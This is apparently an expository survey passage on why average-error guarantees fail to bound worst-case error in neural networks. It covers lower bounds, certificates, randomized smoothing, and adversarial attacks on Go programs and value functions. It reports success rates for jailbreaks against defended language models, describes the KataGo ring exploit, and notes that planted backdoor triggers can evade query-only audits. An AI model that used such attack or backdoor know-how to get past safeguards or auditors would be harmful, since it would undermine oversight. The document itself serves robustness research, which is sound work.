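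To see whether ordinary training shows the same pattern, Berner and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks with randomly drawn weights. They used 40 teachers for each of two input dimensions (one and three) and four sample sizes from 100 to 100,000, and varied the students' width, batch size and random seed, for 8,640 runs in all. The uniform error was clearly larger than the average error throughout, and in one dimension it also seemed to stop improving as the samples increased. In the hardest one-dimensional case with 100 samples, the best student's uniform error was 0.0027, about seven times its root-mean-square error of 0.00039, because the teacher had spikes that fell between the samples. In their separate fit to a wavy function, the uniform error was nearly seventy times as large.

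### What a limit on slope adds

A limit on the slope of the error function e can rule out a narrow bump, which a learner cannot do from samples alone. If e changes slowly, a large error at one input means sizeable errors at nearby inputs, which raise the average.

Let e be L-Lipschitz in the max metric on the unit cube, let inputs be spread evenly over the cube, and let ε be the root-mean-square error. Suppose |e| reaches its maximum M at x<sub>0</sub>. At every input within M/(2L) of x<sub>0</sub>, |e| is still at least M/2. If M is at most 2L, these inputs fill a volume of at least (M/2L)<sup>d</sup>, even if x<sub>0</sub> is in a corner. Therefore

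ε² ≥ (M/2)² × (M/2L)<sup>d</sup>, which gives M ≤ ( 4ε²(2L)<sup>d</sup> )<sup>1/(d+2)</sup>

(If M is greater than 2L, the error exceeds M/2 everywhere, so M is less than 2ε.) With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound deteriorates quickly as the number of coordinates grows:

| Coordinates d | Bound on the uniform error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.75 |

A bound above 1 gives no information about the office assistant's scores, and this one passes 1 at d = 18. A better proof would not make the bound useful in high dimensions, because in 100 dimensions an error that is 0.95 at one corner and decreases away from it with slope 1 has a root-mean-square value of only 0.001. For this inequality to guarantee a uniform error of 0.1 in 100 dimensions, the average error would have to be about 4 × 10<sup>−67</sup>.

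The developer also has to know L. The slope of e is at most the slope of the target plus the slope of the network. The developer can calculate a limit on the network's slope from its weights, but has to assume one for the target. A refusal rule that jumps from 1 to 0 has no finite L.

The bound on the uniform error improves if the error function e is smoother. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of this inequality, due to Gagliardo and Nirenberg. If e has bounded derivatives up to order s, the uniform error is at most a constant times ε<sup>2s/(2s+d)</sup>. With s = 1 the exponent is 2/(d + 2), as in the derivation above. With s = d it is 2/3 in any dimension, so an average error of 0.001 gives a uniform error of at most 0.01 times the constant. The constant depends on the size of the derivatives,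 and in 100 dimensions, setting s = d means assuming that e has well-behaved derivatives up to order 100, which is a strong assumption.

A ReLU network cannot benefit from the higher orders, because its graph has kinks, and e has them too even if the target is smooth. Ding and colleagues proved that this limitation affects least-squares training even with evenly spread inputs, bounded noise, a smooth target and a limit on the network's slope. For some targets the uniform error falls no faster than n<sup>−1/(d+1)</sup> with n examples, even when the average error falls at the best possible rate. For ten inputs and a target with ten bounded derivatives, a thousand times more data cuts the average error by a factor of ten but the uniform error by a factor of less than two.

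They also proved faster uniform rates for networks with smooth activations such as GELU, which many language models use. When the target is built up in stages from functions of only a few variables each, the rate for these networks depends more on the number of variables in each stage than on the total number of inputs. If a developer has reason to believe the target has this form, the choice of activation could noticeably affect the worst-case error, though it has little effect on whether an approximation exists.

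### Adversarial training with corrected labels

Least squares minimizes the average squared error. An alternative is to train on the worst inputs. For each training input X<sub>i</sub> with label Y<sub>i</sub>, adversarial training for regression searches for the point x′ within distance h of X<sub>i</sub> where (Y<sub>i</sub> − f(x′))² is largest, then adjusts f to reduce that value.

Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this method can be inconsistent, meaning that its error need not approach zero as the data grow. For some targets and noise, even the average error stays above a fixed constant with probability at least one half. This happens because the method pushes f towards the label Y<sub>i</sub> at every nearby x′, although the target may have a different value there. If each neighbourhood covered the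 whole cube, the method would push f towards every label at every point, and the best fit would be a constant function.

Imaizumi's correction replaces the fixed label Y<sub>i</sub> with Ŷ(x′), an estimate of the target at x′ itself. A standard method such as averaging the labels of the nearest neighbours can supply the estimate. The network then minimizes

(1/n) Σ max over x′ within h of X<sub>i</sub> of (Ŷ(x′) − f(x′))²

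If the input density has a positive lower bound over the whole cube, making the average of the worst nearby squared errors small also makes the uniform error small. Suppose f's error is largest at x<sub>0</sub>. At least a constant times h<sup>d</sup> of the probability lies within h of x<sub>0</sub>, and the search from each of those inputs can reach x<sub>0</sub>. The average is therefore at least a constant times h<sup>d</sup> times the squared uniform error.

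If the target has β bounded derivatives, the uniform error of the corrected method falls as n<sup>−β/(2β+d)</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a faster rate over all such targets. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2024) shows that if an attacker can shift the input, the best achievable error is this rate plus a term for how much the target varies within the permitted shift. For a target with a jump, more data cannot remove that second term.

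Imaizumi's optimal rate is consistent with the lower bound of Berner and colleagues. With β = 1, the rate means that a uniform error of ε takes on the order of ε<sup>−(d+2)</sup> examples, which also grows exponentially with d. For 15 inputs and an error of 0.1 this is 10<sup>17</sup>, ignoring constants. The figure of 10<sup>160</sup> is much larger because it allows for targets with very steep slopes. A bump that fits between that many samples and still reaches 1/1024 has a slope of about 100 million, whereas Imaizumi fixes a limit on the target's derivatives in advance.

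The practical value of the corrected method is less clear. Its proof assumes that the estimate Ŷ already converges uniformly to the target, so the network's uniform accuracy comes from a simpler method that a developer could deploy directly. The error bound contains a factor of h<sup>−d</sup>, which is about two million for the largest simulated case, with h = 1/8 and seven inputs. The lower bound on the input density also excludes regions where P has no probability, which is where off-distribution inputs are most worrying.

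As the number of examples grew from 400 to 1,600 in Imaizumi's simulations, the largest error of the corrected method fell steadily in nearly every case, while the largest error of least squares fell more slowly or not at all. Adversarial training without the correction sometimes did equally well. Imaizumi measured the largest error over 10,000 random points, which in seven dimensions could easily miss a narrow peak in the error.

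### Stable sampling of tanh networks

The bump proof for ReLU networks depends on a function that is exactly zero at every sample and positive somewhere else. A network with hyperbolic tangent (tanh) activations cannot be exactly zero on one region and positive on another, because it is an analytic function. Two analytic functions that agree throughout one open region, however small, agree everywhere.

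In November 2026, Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, used this property to prove a striking positive result. Fix an architecture with P parameters, a compact region K, and an open region W inside K. For almost every choice of 2P + 1 sample points in W, and for every compact set Ξ of "regular" parameter settings, there is a number δ > 0 such that any two networks u and v with parameters in Ξ satisfy

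max over the samples of |u(x<sub>i</sub>) − v(x<sub>i</sub>)| ≥ δ × sup over K of |u(x) − v(x)|

If a learner finds a v that matches the target u to within η at the samples, the uniform error is at most η/δ over all of K, including the part outside W. About 22,000 samples suffice for a tanh network with 11,000 parameters, the same number as in the ReLU example.

A parameter setting is regular if every hidden neuron has at least one non-zero incoming weight and one non-zero outgoing weight, and no two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, up to a change of sign. Each condition rules out a way of changing the parameters without changing the function. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its bias can take any value without affecting the function. Almost all parameter settings are regular.

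The number 2P + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A pair of networks has 2P parameters. Among pairs that compute different functions, each generic point at which they must agree lowers the dimension of the set by at least one, so no such pair agrees at all 2P + 1 points. Exact samples therefore determine the function. To bound the error when the match is only approximate, Grohs and Trödler proved that at a regular parameter setting, every small change in the parameters produces a proportionate change at the samples. Compactness of Ξ then gives one δ for all pairs.

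The conclusion about inputs outside W is the most attractive part for the safety of a real system, since it would extend a guarantee to regions without training data. But W has to be open, so the samples must vary in every input coordinate. The CoinRun training levels always had the coin at the right-hand end, so they filled no open region in a space that includes the coin's position, and the theorem would not cover them. It also would not cover an assistant whose training requests never involve a payment. The theorem may not apply to text either, because it concerns almost every choice of points and a finite set of texts has no volume.

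The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the target is a tanh network of exactly the chosen architecture. If it isn't, the learner can choose the network in Ξ whose largest error on the samples is smallest. That network's uniform error is at most 1 + 2/δ times that of the best network in Ξ. With δ = 0.01 and a best possible error of 0.001, the bound is about 0.2. With δ = 0.001 it is about 2, which is uninformative for scores between 0 and 1.

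Restricting Ξ to a compact set of regular settings is a stronger condition than it looks because, although irregular settings are rare, Ξ must keep some distance from all of them, and δ may shrink towards zero as Ξ approaches them. Developers commonly train networks larger than the task requires. If a smaller network can compute the target, the obvious way to write it in the larger architecture leaves a neuron idle, which makes the setting irregular.

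The result then depends on δ, for which the proof gives no numerical value. A lower bound on δ depends on how strongly the samples change under small parameter changes and on how far apart the samples are for networks with clearly different parameters. Computing the second quantity would require searching over all pairs of networks in Ξ.

An earlier paper, *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, June 2026), shows how small δ can be. It studies learners that receive function values only to a finite precision. Its proof passes values through a long chain of tanh layers to form a bump whose tails shrink with every layer. The tails never reach zero, but they soon fall below the precision of the samples, so the learner can't distinguish them from zero.

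They proved that for networks with 15 inputs, 12 layers of width 45 and weights no larger than 2, with a precision of 10<sup>−69</sup>, even 10<sup>71</sup> samples leave a worst-case uniform error of at least 0.49. Such a network has 21,466 parameters, so by the November theorem 42,933 exact samples determine it. The results are compatible because some pairs of these networks differ by only about 2 × 10<sup>−69</sup> at the samples but by about 0.5 somewhere else. If a set Ξ includes such pairs, or regular networks very near them, its δ is at most about 4 × 10<sup>−69</sup>. Such nearby regular networks exist because regular settings lie arbitrarily close to any others. An error in the last digit of an ordinary computer number, around 10<sup>−16</sup>, would then be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

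A narrower Ξ might have a much larger δ, but the developer would need a reason to believe that the target lies in it. The learner must also find the matching network. Grohs and Trödler proved that a form of gradient descent converges to this network from exact samples if training starts close enough to the right parameters, but they give no method for finding such a starting point. Their theorem is best understood as a proof that exponentially many samples are not always necessary, and it does not yet provide a usable bound for any trained system.

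### Whether worst-case targets resemble real ones

A lower bound like the one Berner and colleagues proved needs only one bad target for each learner. They acknowledge this and leave open whether poor performance is typical. The bumps look contrived, and it is hard to think of a natural task in which the right answer changes 100 million times faster than the input. The spikes in their randomly drawn teachers are some evidence that steep features arise without anyone designing them. However, they looked for the hardest of 40 teachers, and random weights are not a model of real tasks either.

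Uniform accuracy can be learned from a manageable number of samples if the target has a simple structure that the developer knows. *Tight L<sub>∞</sub> Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that are polynomials of degree at most k in n yes-or-no features, so no term combines more than k features. For a fixed k, uniform accuracy takes on the order of n<sup>k</sup> exact samples, or n<sup>k+1</sup> noisy ones. With 100 features and k = 2, 5,051 exact samples are enough. Average accuracy still takes far fewer samples, and the number grows only with the logarithm of n.

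However, a low degree excludes the kind of rule that makes rare inputs a concern. Suppose the right answer changes only when 20 particular features are all present. This rule has degree 20, and a general polynomial of that degree in 100 features has more than 10<sup>20</sup> coefficients. If the developer wrongly assumes k = 2, the uniform guarantee no longer holds, and testing on ordinary data may never reveal the mistake.

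The worst-case error can also be large without a spike. Van Doornmalen and colleagues show this with functions of degree one. In their example, each feature is +1 or −1, the target is the average of 40,000 features, and the learned function is the negative of the target. For random inputs, both functions are nearly always very close to zero, and the root-mean-square error is 0.01. But someone who searches for the input with the highest score under the learned function will choose −1 for every feature, which gives the lowest possible score under the target. A uniform error of 0.01 would have limited the loss from the search to 0.02.

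Simple targets don't guarantee good worst-case results in practice either. The rule that separates Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres is very simple, yet their trained network still had errors close to typical inputs. The lower bounds don't explain that failure, since a learner designed to fit spheres could have found the exact rule from a handful of points. The network failed because ordinary training didn't use the fact that the data lay on spheres.

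Worst-case targets are realistic when an auditor can only query someone else's model. The auditor is trying to learn an unknown function that really is a neural network. A developer who plants a hidden failure in it can choose a trigger that the auditor is unlikely to test, much as the proof places its bump in an empty cell. If the developer may have done this, query access alone can't guarantee uniform accuracy with a practical number of queries. An auditor who can read the weights has more than point samples, so these lower bounds no longer apply.

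## Worst-case error near each input

Learning a function to uniform accuracy over a whole input space usually takes far too many samples, so most research on adversarial inputs has a smaller aim: to limit the error near inputs that actually occur. For a radius h, the local worst-case error is

E<sub>P</sub>[ sup |e(x′)| over all x′ in K within distance h of x ]

This measure is the average, over inputs x drawn from P, of the largest error within distance h of x. When h = 0, it equals the mean absolute error, because only x itself is considered. When h is large enough to reach all of K from any input, it equals the uniform error. The measure never decreases as h grows.

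The office assistant errs only on the one-in-a-million set A, so its local worst-case error is the probability that an ordinary request lies within h of some member of A. If 2 per cent of ordinary requests lie that close, the error rises from one in a million to 0.02. The increase can be much larger. On the inner of Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres, errors were too rare for random testing to find, but the average distance from a point to the nearest error was only 0.18. By Markov's inequality, at least half the points on that sphere are therefore within 0.36 of an error.

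The measure also equals the largest mean error under any deployment distribution Q obtained by moving each input drawn from P by at most h. The density ratio can be infinite, because Q may consist entirely of inputs that P never produces, such as misspelled versions of ordinary requests. But a request about payments may be far from everything in the training data, and the measure then excludes it. If no ordinary request lies near A, the local worst-case error stays at one in a million, even though an attacker who knows a member of A can still send it.

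### Adversarial training and failed attacks

Adversarial training tries to minimize the local worst-case loss on the training sample:

minimize over f: (1/n) Σ max over x′ within h of X<sub>i</sub> of loss(f(x′), Y<sub>i</sub>)

Each adjustment to the network changes where it makes mistakes, so the search for the worst nearby input has to start again. Imaizumi's correction replaces the fixed label Y<sub>i</sub> to account for targets that vary within the neighbourhood.

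Finding the exact maximum error near an input is rarely feasible for a large network. The error at any nearby input that a search finds is a lower bound on that maximum, so an attack that finds no error does not rule out a large one.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weak attack can make a defence look much more effective than it is. On 50 harmful requests to a defended language model, an attack that ignored the defence during its search succeeded 8 per cent of the time. With the same search budget, an attack on the model and defence together succeeded 88 per cent of the time, and a longer search raised this to 99.3 per cent. In tests of three models, each with four deterministic defences, the strongest attack succeeded on every request in eleven of the twelve combinations and on 98 per cent of requests in the other.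 These attacks used full access to the system, so the defences may still stop an attacker with less information.

Defences that randomly alter the prompt appeared to do much better, still refusing 62 to 88 per cent of requests. Chen and colleagues doubt these figures. They think the randomness mainly obstructed the attack's search, since the attack could add 20 tokens to a request, which is enough to change how a safety detector interprets it. To find out how robust such a defence is, a developer also needs an upper bound on the worst error.

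### Certificates from a limit on slope

A certificate proves that the system makes the same decision for every input within some distance of x. The simplest kind uses a limit L on the slope of the learned function. Suppose the assistant acts on a request only if its score is above 0.5, and a given request scores 0.1. The score would have to rise by more than 0.4 to change the decision. If L = 2, the score can rise by at most 0.4 within a distance of 0.2, so the decision is the same for every request that close.

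If the error function e also has slope at most L, then |e(x′)| ≤ |e(x)| + Lh for every x′ within h of x. Averaging over P gives

local worst-case error ≤ mean absolute error + Lh

With a mean error of 0.001, L = 1 and h = 0.05, the bound is 0.051 in any number of dimensions. The corresponding inequality for uniform error was useless in 100 dimensions because it also covers inputs far from the data.

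A limit on the network's slope, without one on the target's, shows only that the decision is stable, and a wrong decision can be stable too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses a certification procedure to find a misclassified input and certify that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout a ball around it.

A useful L is hard to find. Each layer can stretch distances by at most some factor, and the product of these factors is a valid L, but it may be much larger than the network's true maximum slope. With ten layers that can each double a distance, the product is 1,024, and the certified distance in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.0004. Computing the true maximum slope exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Standard attention layers have no finite L over an unbounded input space.

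Researchers have therefore designed layers that satisfy a limit by construction. One such layer computes

x − τW<sup>T</sup>σ(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

where σ is ReLU and ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. With a single coordinate and a single neuron, the slope is 1 where the neuron is off and 1 − τW² where it is on. Since τW² lies between 0 and 2, the slope is always between −1 and 1. Stacking any number of these layers keeps it there.

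In February 2026, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, proved that transformers built from such layers, with a similarly modified form of attention, are still universal approximators for targets that meet the same slope limits. A target takes a query token x and a context μ, and returns one number. It must have slope at most 1 in x and at most C in μ. For every such target Λ\* and every ε > 0, there is a transformer Λ that satisfies both limits and has

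sup over all μ and x of |Λ(μ, x) − Λ\*(μ, x)| ≤ ε

The token vectors must lie in a compact set, but the context can have any length because the theorem treats a context of n tokens as a probability distribution that gives each token a weight of 1/n. The distance between two contexts is the least average distance that the token vectors must move to turn one into the other.

That choice of distance is restrictive for language. Replacing one token in a context of 1,000 with a vector 2 units away moves the context by 0.002. If that replacement should change the score from 0 to 1, C must be at least 500, and a context ten times longer needs a C ten times larger. If changing one token can reverse the target's right answer at every context length, no finite C exists and the theorem does not cover that target.

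The theorem shows that a transformer with a slope limit can still represent a suitably smooth target, but it doesn't certify any trained model. The permitted step size in each attention layer depends on the range of that layer's inputs, which is hard to estimate, and the paper names tractable limits as the next problem. The first and last linear maps can also exceed the slope limit, so a developer would have to check the whole network. The proof covers only single-number outputs, whereas a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary.

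### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without any limit on the network's slope. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact radius for Gaussian noise. The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the network gives the more common one with probability p, no change to x of Euclidean length less than

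R = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

Moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Suppose a network gives the common answer on a share p of the original cloud. This share falls most when the network gives that answer only on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. In this worst case, the share falls to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − r/σ), which reaches 1/2 when r = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p).

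Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network answers "decline" for all of 1,000 noisy copies. By the 3/n rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence. Since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.997) is about 2.75, the certified radius is about 1.37. Getting the same answer for all of a million copies would raise it only to about 2.26. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the network's task harder and so tends to lower p.

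Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against any change of length below 0.5. With colour values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 could alter one value of one pixel by 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it would alter each by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Rotating the picture slightly would produce a far larger change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that this kind of noise certifies only round neighbourhoods and describes work on other shapes.

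### What "near" means for text

Text has no natural counterpart to a small change in brightness. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) compares three distances. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts have different tokens. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Semantic distance compares a language model's numerical representations of the texts' meanings.

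"Wipe the backup drive" and "Don't wipe the backup drive" differ by one inserted word but call for different responses. "Erase the disk that holds our copies" shares almost no words with the first request but calls for the same response. A certificate that the response stays the same for all texts within one edit would guarantee a mistake on the first pair, and it would not cover the paraphrase. Semantic distance should handle both cases better, but it depends on the model that supplies the representations, and models represent meaning differently, especially in specialized subjects.

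Most certificates for language models therefore measure a change to the input by the number of tokens edited. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies against a limited number of substitutions, while *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random to certify against insertions, deletions and substitutions together.

A simpler scheme, which hides words at random, shows how such certificates work. Suppose a request has 20 words, a detector sees random samples of 5 of them, and it votes "decline" on 90 per cent of these samples. One changed word appears in a quarter of the samples, so the detector still votes "decline" on at least 65 per cent and the majority decision cannot change. If two words are changed, at least one of them appears in about 45 per cent of the samples, which could cut the "decline" votes to 45 per cent, so the certified radius is one word.

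Showing the detector only 2 of the 20 words would allow a radius of up to five if the vote were unanimous. But "backup" and "drive" alone are not enough to determine whether the user wants to wipe anything. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes this trade-off for a certificate of the same kind. At the other extreme, a detector that is shown every word has no certified radius, because a changed word appears in every sample.

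Chen and colleagues obtained some of the larger certified radii for safety detectors built on language models. As in the proof for Gaussian noise, they consider all detectors consistent with the observed votes and find the one that would lose most from a change. With random token replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. When the attacker could change only tokens in a region appended to the request, one based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41. Both figures are well below the 20 tokens that the paper's own attacks could add. The certificates cover only a detector's yes-or-no decision about a prompt, not the text that a language model writes in reply.

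Evidence about changes that preserve meaning comes from tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions and found that, on average, models' answers varied between wordings for 15 to 30 per cent of the questions. Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Easy questions in four versions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or visual details but keep the same logic and difficulty. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would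 answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each. That chance averaged 86 per cent for the same five models, ranging from 80.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop is inevitable, because a family fails if any of its sixteen answers is wrong. If each answer independently had a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, only 61 per cent of families would pass. The real scores are higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9 per cent chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5 per cent chance of answering it correctly all four times, so nearly all its failures were on questions it got wrong every time. Repeating a question it had answered correctly would therefore rarely expose an error, but asking a variant might.

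Among the twelve best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four versions. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models answered it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three combined. Most of the models would have appeared reliable on this task if the test had omitted that version.

The strict score falls between average error and local worst-case error. The researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven earlier models had failed it, so the variants are harder than random rewordings. But nobody searched separately for variants that each of the 18 models would fail, and such a search might well find more failures. There is also no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, but they didn't answer the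 variants or repeat the test.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, where extra reasoning helped much less. For Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved the strict score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 points on vision. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle after its wording had changed. These answers stayed the same when they should have changed with the question, so a certificate of stability would have counted them as successes.

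### Adversarial policies in Go

Researchers don't need to define "near" in Go, because the rules specify exactly what an opponent can do. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, and the positions it examines are called visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it plays much better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings and 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million visits. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, and KataGo fails to detect that the whole ring is about to be captured. The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to amateurs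 who don't know the trick. Its win rate gives only a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent could do against KataGo than against perfect play.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that further training against a defended network raised that adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent, using only 8 per cent of the computation that had gone into the defence.

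They also tried nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary trained against each other in turn. KataGo learned to beat the earlier adversaries, but new ones still found weaknesses. *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*, two web pages about the project, add results at other search settings:

| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
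| 2022, no defence | original ring attack | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023 | same attack | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| December 2023 | attack without a ring | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, with more such training | larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
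| After nine rounds | adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | *Iterated adversarial training* |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people easily learn to recognize. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore some kinds of position.

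People can exploit the weakness too. *Human games*, another page from the project, reports that the researcher and Go expert Kellin Pelrine beat a leading KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. Strong players do much less well with ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, received a two-stone head start and beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

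Former world champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people could still beat the best Go programs with apparently senseless moves (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He gave no win rates, so the experiments are much stronger evidence.

More recently, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes two agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that were closely matched when they played each other. Against opponents trained to exploit them, their results differed by 28 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and a better-trained opponent could find more weaknesses in either agent.

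## Value functions and control

A program that acts over many steps has to judge each action partly by where it leads. Many such programs, including KataGo, learn a value function for this purpose. It gives each state (the situation the system is in) the total reward that a policy can expect from there on. If the policy π receives reward r<sub>t</sub> at step t, its value in state s is

v<sup>π</sup>(s) = E[ r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + … ], starting from s

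The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no value exceeds 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The optimal value v\*(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach from s, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

v\*(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + γE[v\*(s′)] )

where s′ is the state that follows action a. A policy that always takes the action with the highest total in this equation is optimal. In practice developers have only an estimate v, and the greedy policy for v chooses actions as if v were v\*.

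Errors in an estimate do more harm when a policy acts on it. Suppose the office assistant can finish a job in 100 ways. It has tried 99 of them, each worth 50, and estimates them correctly. Nobody has tried the last one, which is worth 10, but the network estimates its value at 60. The average error over the training data is zero, yet the greedy policy picks the untried method every time. The policy favors overestimated actions, and its choices determine the deployment distribution Q, so this failure doesn't require an attacker. The training targets also use the maximum estimate, which spreads the overestimate to earlier states. In *A Tutorial*, Che (2025) counts such overestimates among the main difficulties of offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record without trying anything new.

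### When uniform accuracy is too weak

Value iteration starts from some v and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Policy iteration estimates the value of the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for that estimate, and repeats. In a large problem each iteration makes some error. If that error is at most ε in every state, both algorithms have the same classical guarantee. In the long run, the loss from using their policy π<sub>k</sub> satisfies

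‖v\* − v<sup>π<sub>k</sub></sup>‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0198/0.0001 = 198. No policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is vacuous, even though every iteration is accurate to 0.01 in every state. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require an ε of about 0.00005.

For value iteration, the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) come from separate steps. Each iteration shrinks the existing error by a factor of γ and adds at most ε, so the error in the value function settles at or below ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 here. If a value function is wrong by at most δ, its greedy action is at most 2γδ worse than the best one, by the same calculation as for any scores with a small uniform error. The policy can lose that much at every step, for a discounted total of up to 2γδ/(1 − γ), which is 198 when δ = 1.

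An example in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that the worst case the bound allows can occur. The example has a row of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. From any state after the first, the program can either move down one state without penalty or stay and incur a penalty, which is larger in higher states. Moving is always the right choice, and the optimal value is 0 in every state.

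Value iteration starts from these exact values. In each iteration, one state's estimate is 0.01 too low and the next state's is 0.01 too high. With γ = 0.99, the estimates for states 69 and 70 reach about −0.5 and +0.5 after 69 iterations. Moving down from state 70 carries no penalty and leads to state 69, with its estimated value of −0.5. Staying carries a penalty of 0.99 but keeps the estimated value of +0.5. After discounting, both options come to about −0.495, so the algorithm may choose to stay. The resulting policy stays in state 70 forever and accumulates a discounted penalty of 99, although no single penalty up to that state exceeds 1 and no value estimate is off by more than about 0.5.

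Scherrer and Lesner also found a remedy, which is to keep the policy from every iteration and run each for one step, newest first, instead of running only the last one. This lowers the bound to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 1.98. In the example, the newest policy stays in state 70 for one step. The previous policy errs only in state 69, so it moves down from state 70, and each older policy also moves down. The total loss is 0.99. Keeping only the last 100 policies and cycling through them gives a bound of about 3.1.

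### From uniform to average error

Training does not control the uniform error. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual algorithms. In fitted value iteration, for example, the developer samples states from a distribution P, simulates each action several times from each state, and uses the results to estimate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. A regression then fits the next value function to these estimates. This keeps an average error under P small, typically in L<sup>2</sup>, but the error in a rarely sampled state can be large in every iteration.

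Munos recovered a guarantee from average error with a concentrability coefficient, which measures how well P covers the states that actions can lead to. Scherrer (2007), in *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration*, states the result with the coefficient

C = max over s, a and s′ of Pr(s′ | s, a) / P(s′)

If every iteration has L<sup>p</sup>(P) error at most ε, the long-run loss is at most

2γC<sup>1/p</sup>ε/(1 − γ)²

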